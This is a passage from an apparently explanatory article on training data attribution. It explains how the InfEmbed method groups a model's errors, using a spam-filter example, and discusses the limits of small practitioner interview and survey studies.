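(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

Here y is the true label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, p is the model's predicted probabilities, and x is the network's internal representation of the case. Suppose a spam filter gives two genuine messages a 0.9 probability of being spam. Each has an error of −0.9 for "spam" and +0.9 for "ham", so the first factor is 1.62. The factor is −1.62 if one of the two is instead a spam message that the filter let through with the same confidence. Two false alarms that the network represents alike therefore tend to end up in the same group, and missed spam in another.

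The developer can then look up the training examples that contributed most to the mistakes in a group. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed beat earlier methods on two standard tests of how well a method finds groups of errors. InfEmbed suits what the developers wanted, but it needs test cases with known answers, so it can't warn an end user about a new output. The claim that the mistakes in a group share a cause also depends on the influence scores being faithful.

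### How much weight self-reports can bear

These studies are small, and the researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts. If ten randomly chosen practitioners had all been unfamiliar with training data attribution, up to about a quarter of all practitioners could still have known of it, at the 95% confidence level. The ten were not randomly chosen, so the uncertainty is greater. The 31 survey participants judged an unfamiliar tool in an imaginary job.

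People can also be mistaken about why they prefer something. Some participants chose the loss for the bird app because they thought it contained information about all the classes, although the usual loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Others may say that a description of the training data would improve their trust, but it may not make them any better at deciding which outputs to accept. Neither the interviews nor the survey tested whether it does.

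Self-reports are more reliable about working conditions than about whether explanations would help. Doctors know from daily experience whether they have time to read explanations, but they can only guess whether seeing similar cases would help them decide when to trust the model.
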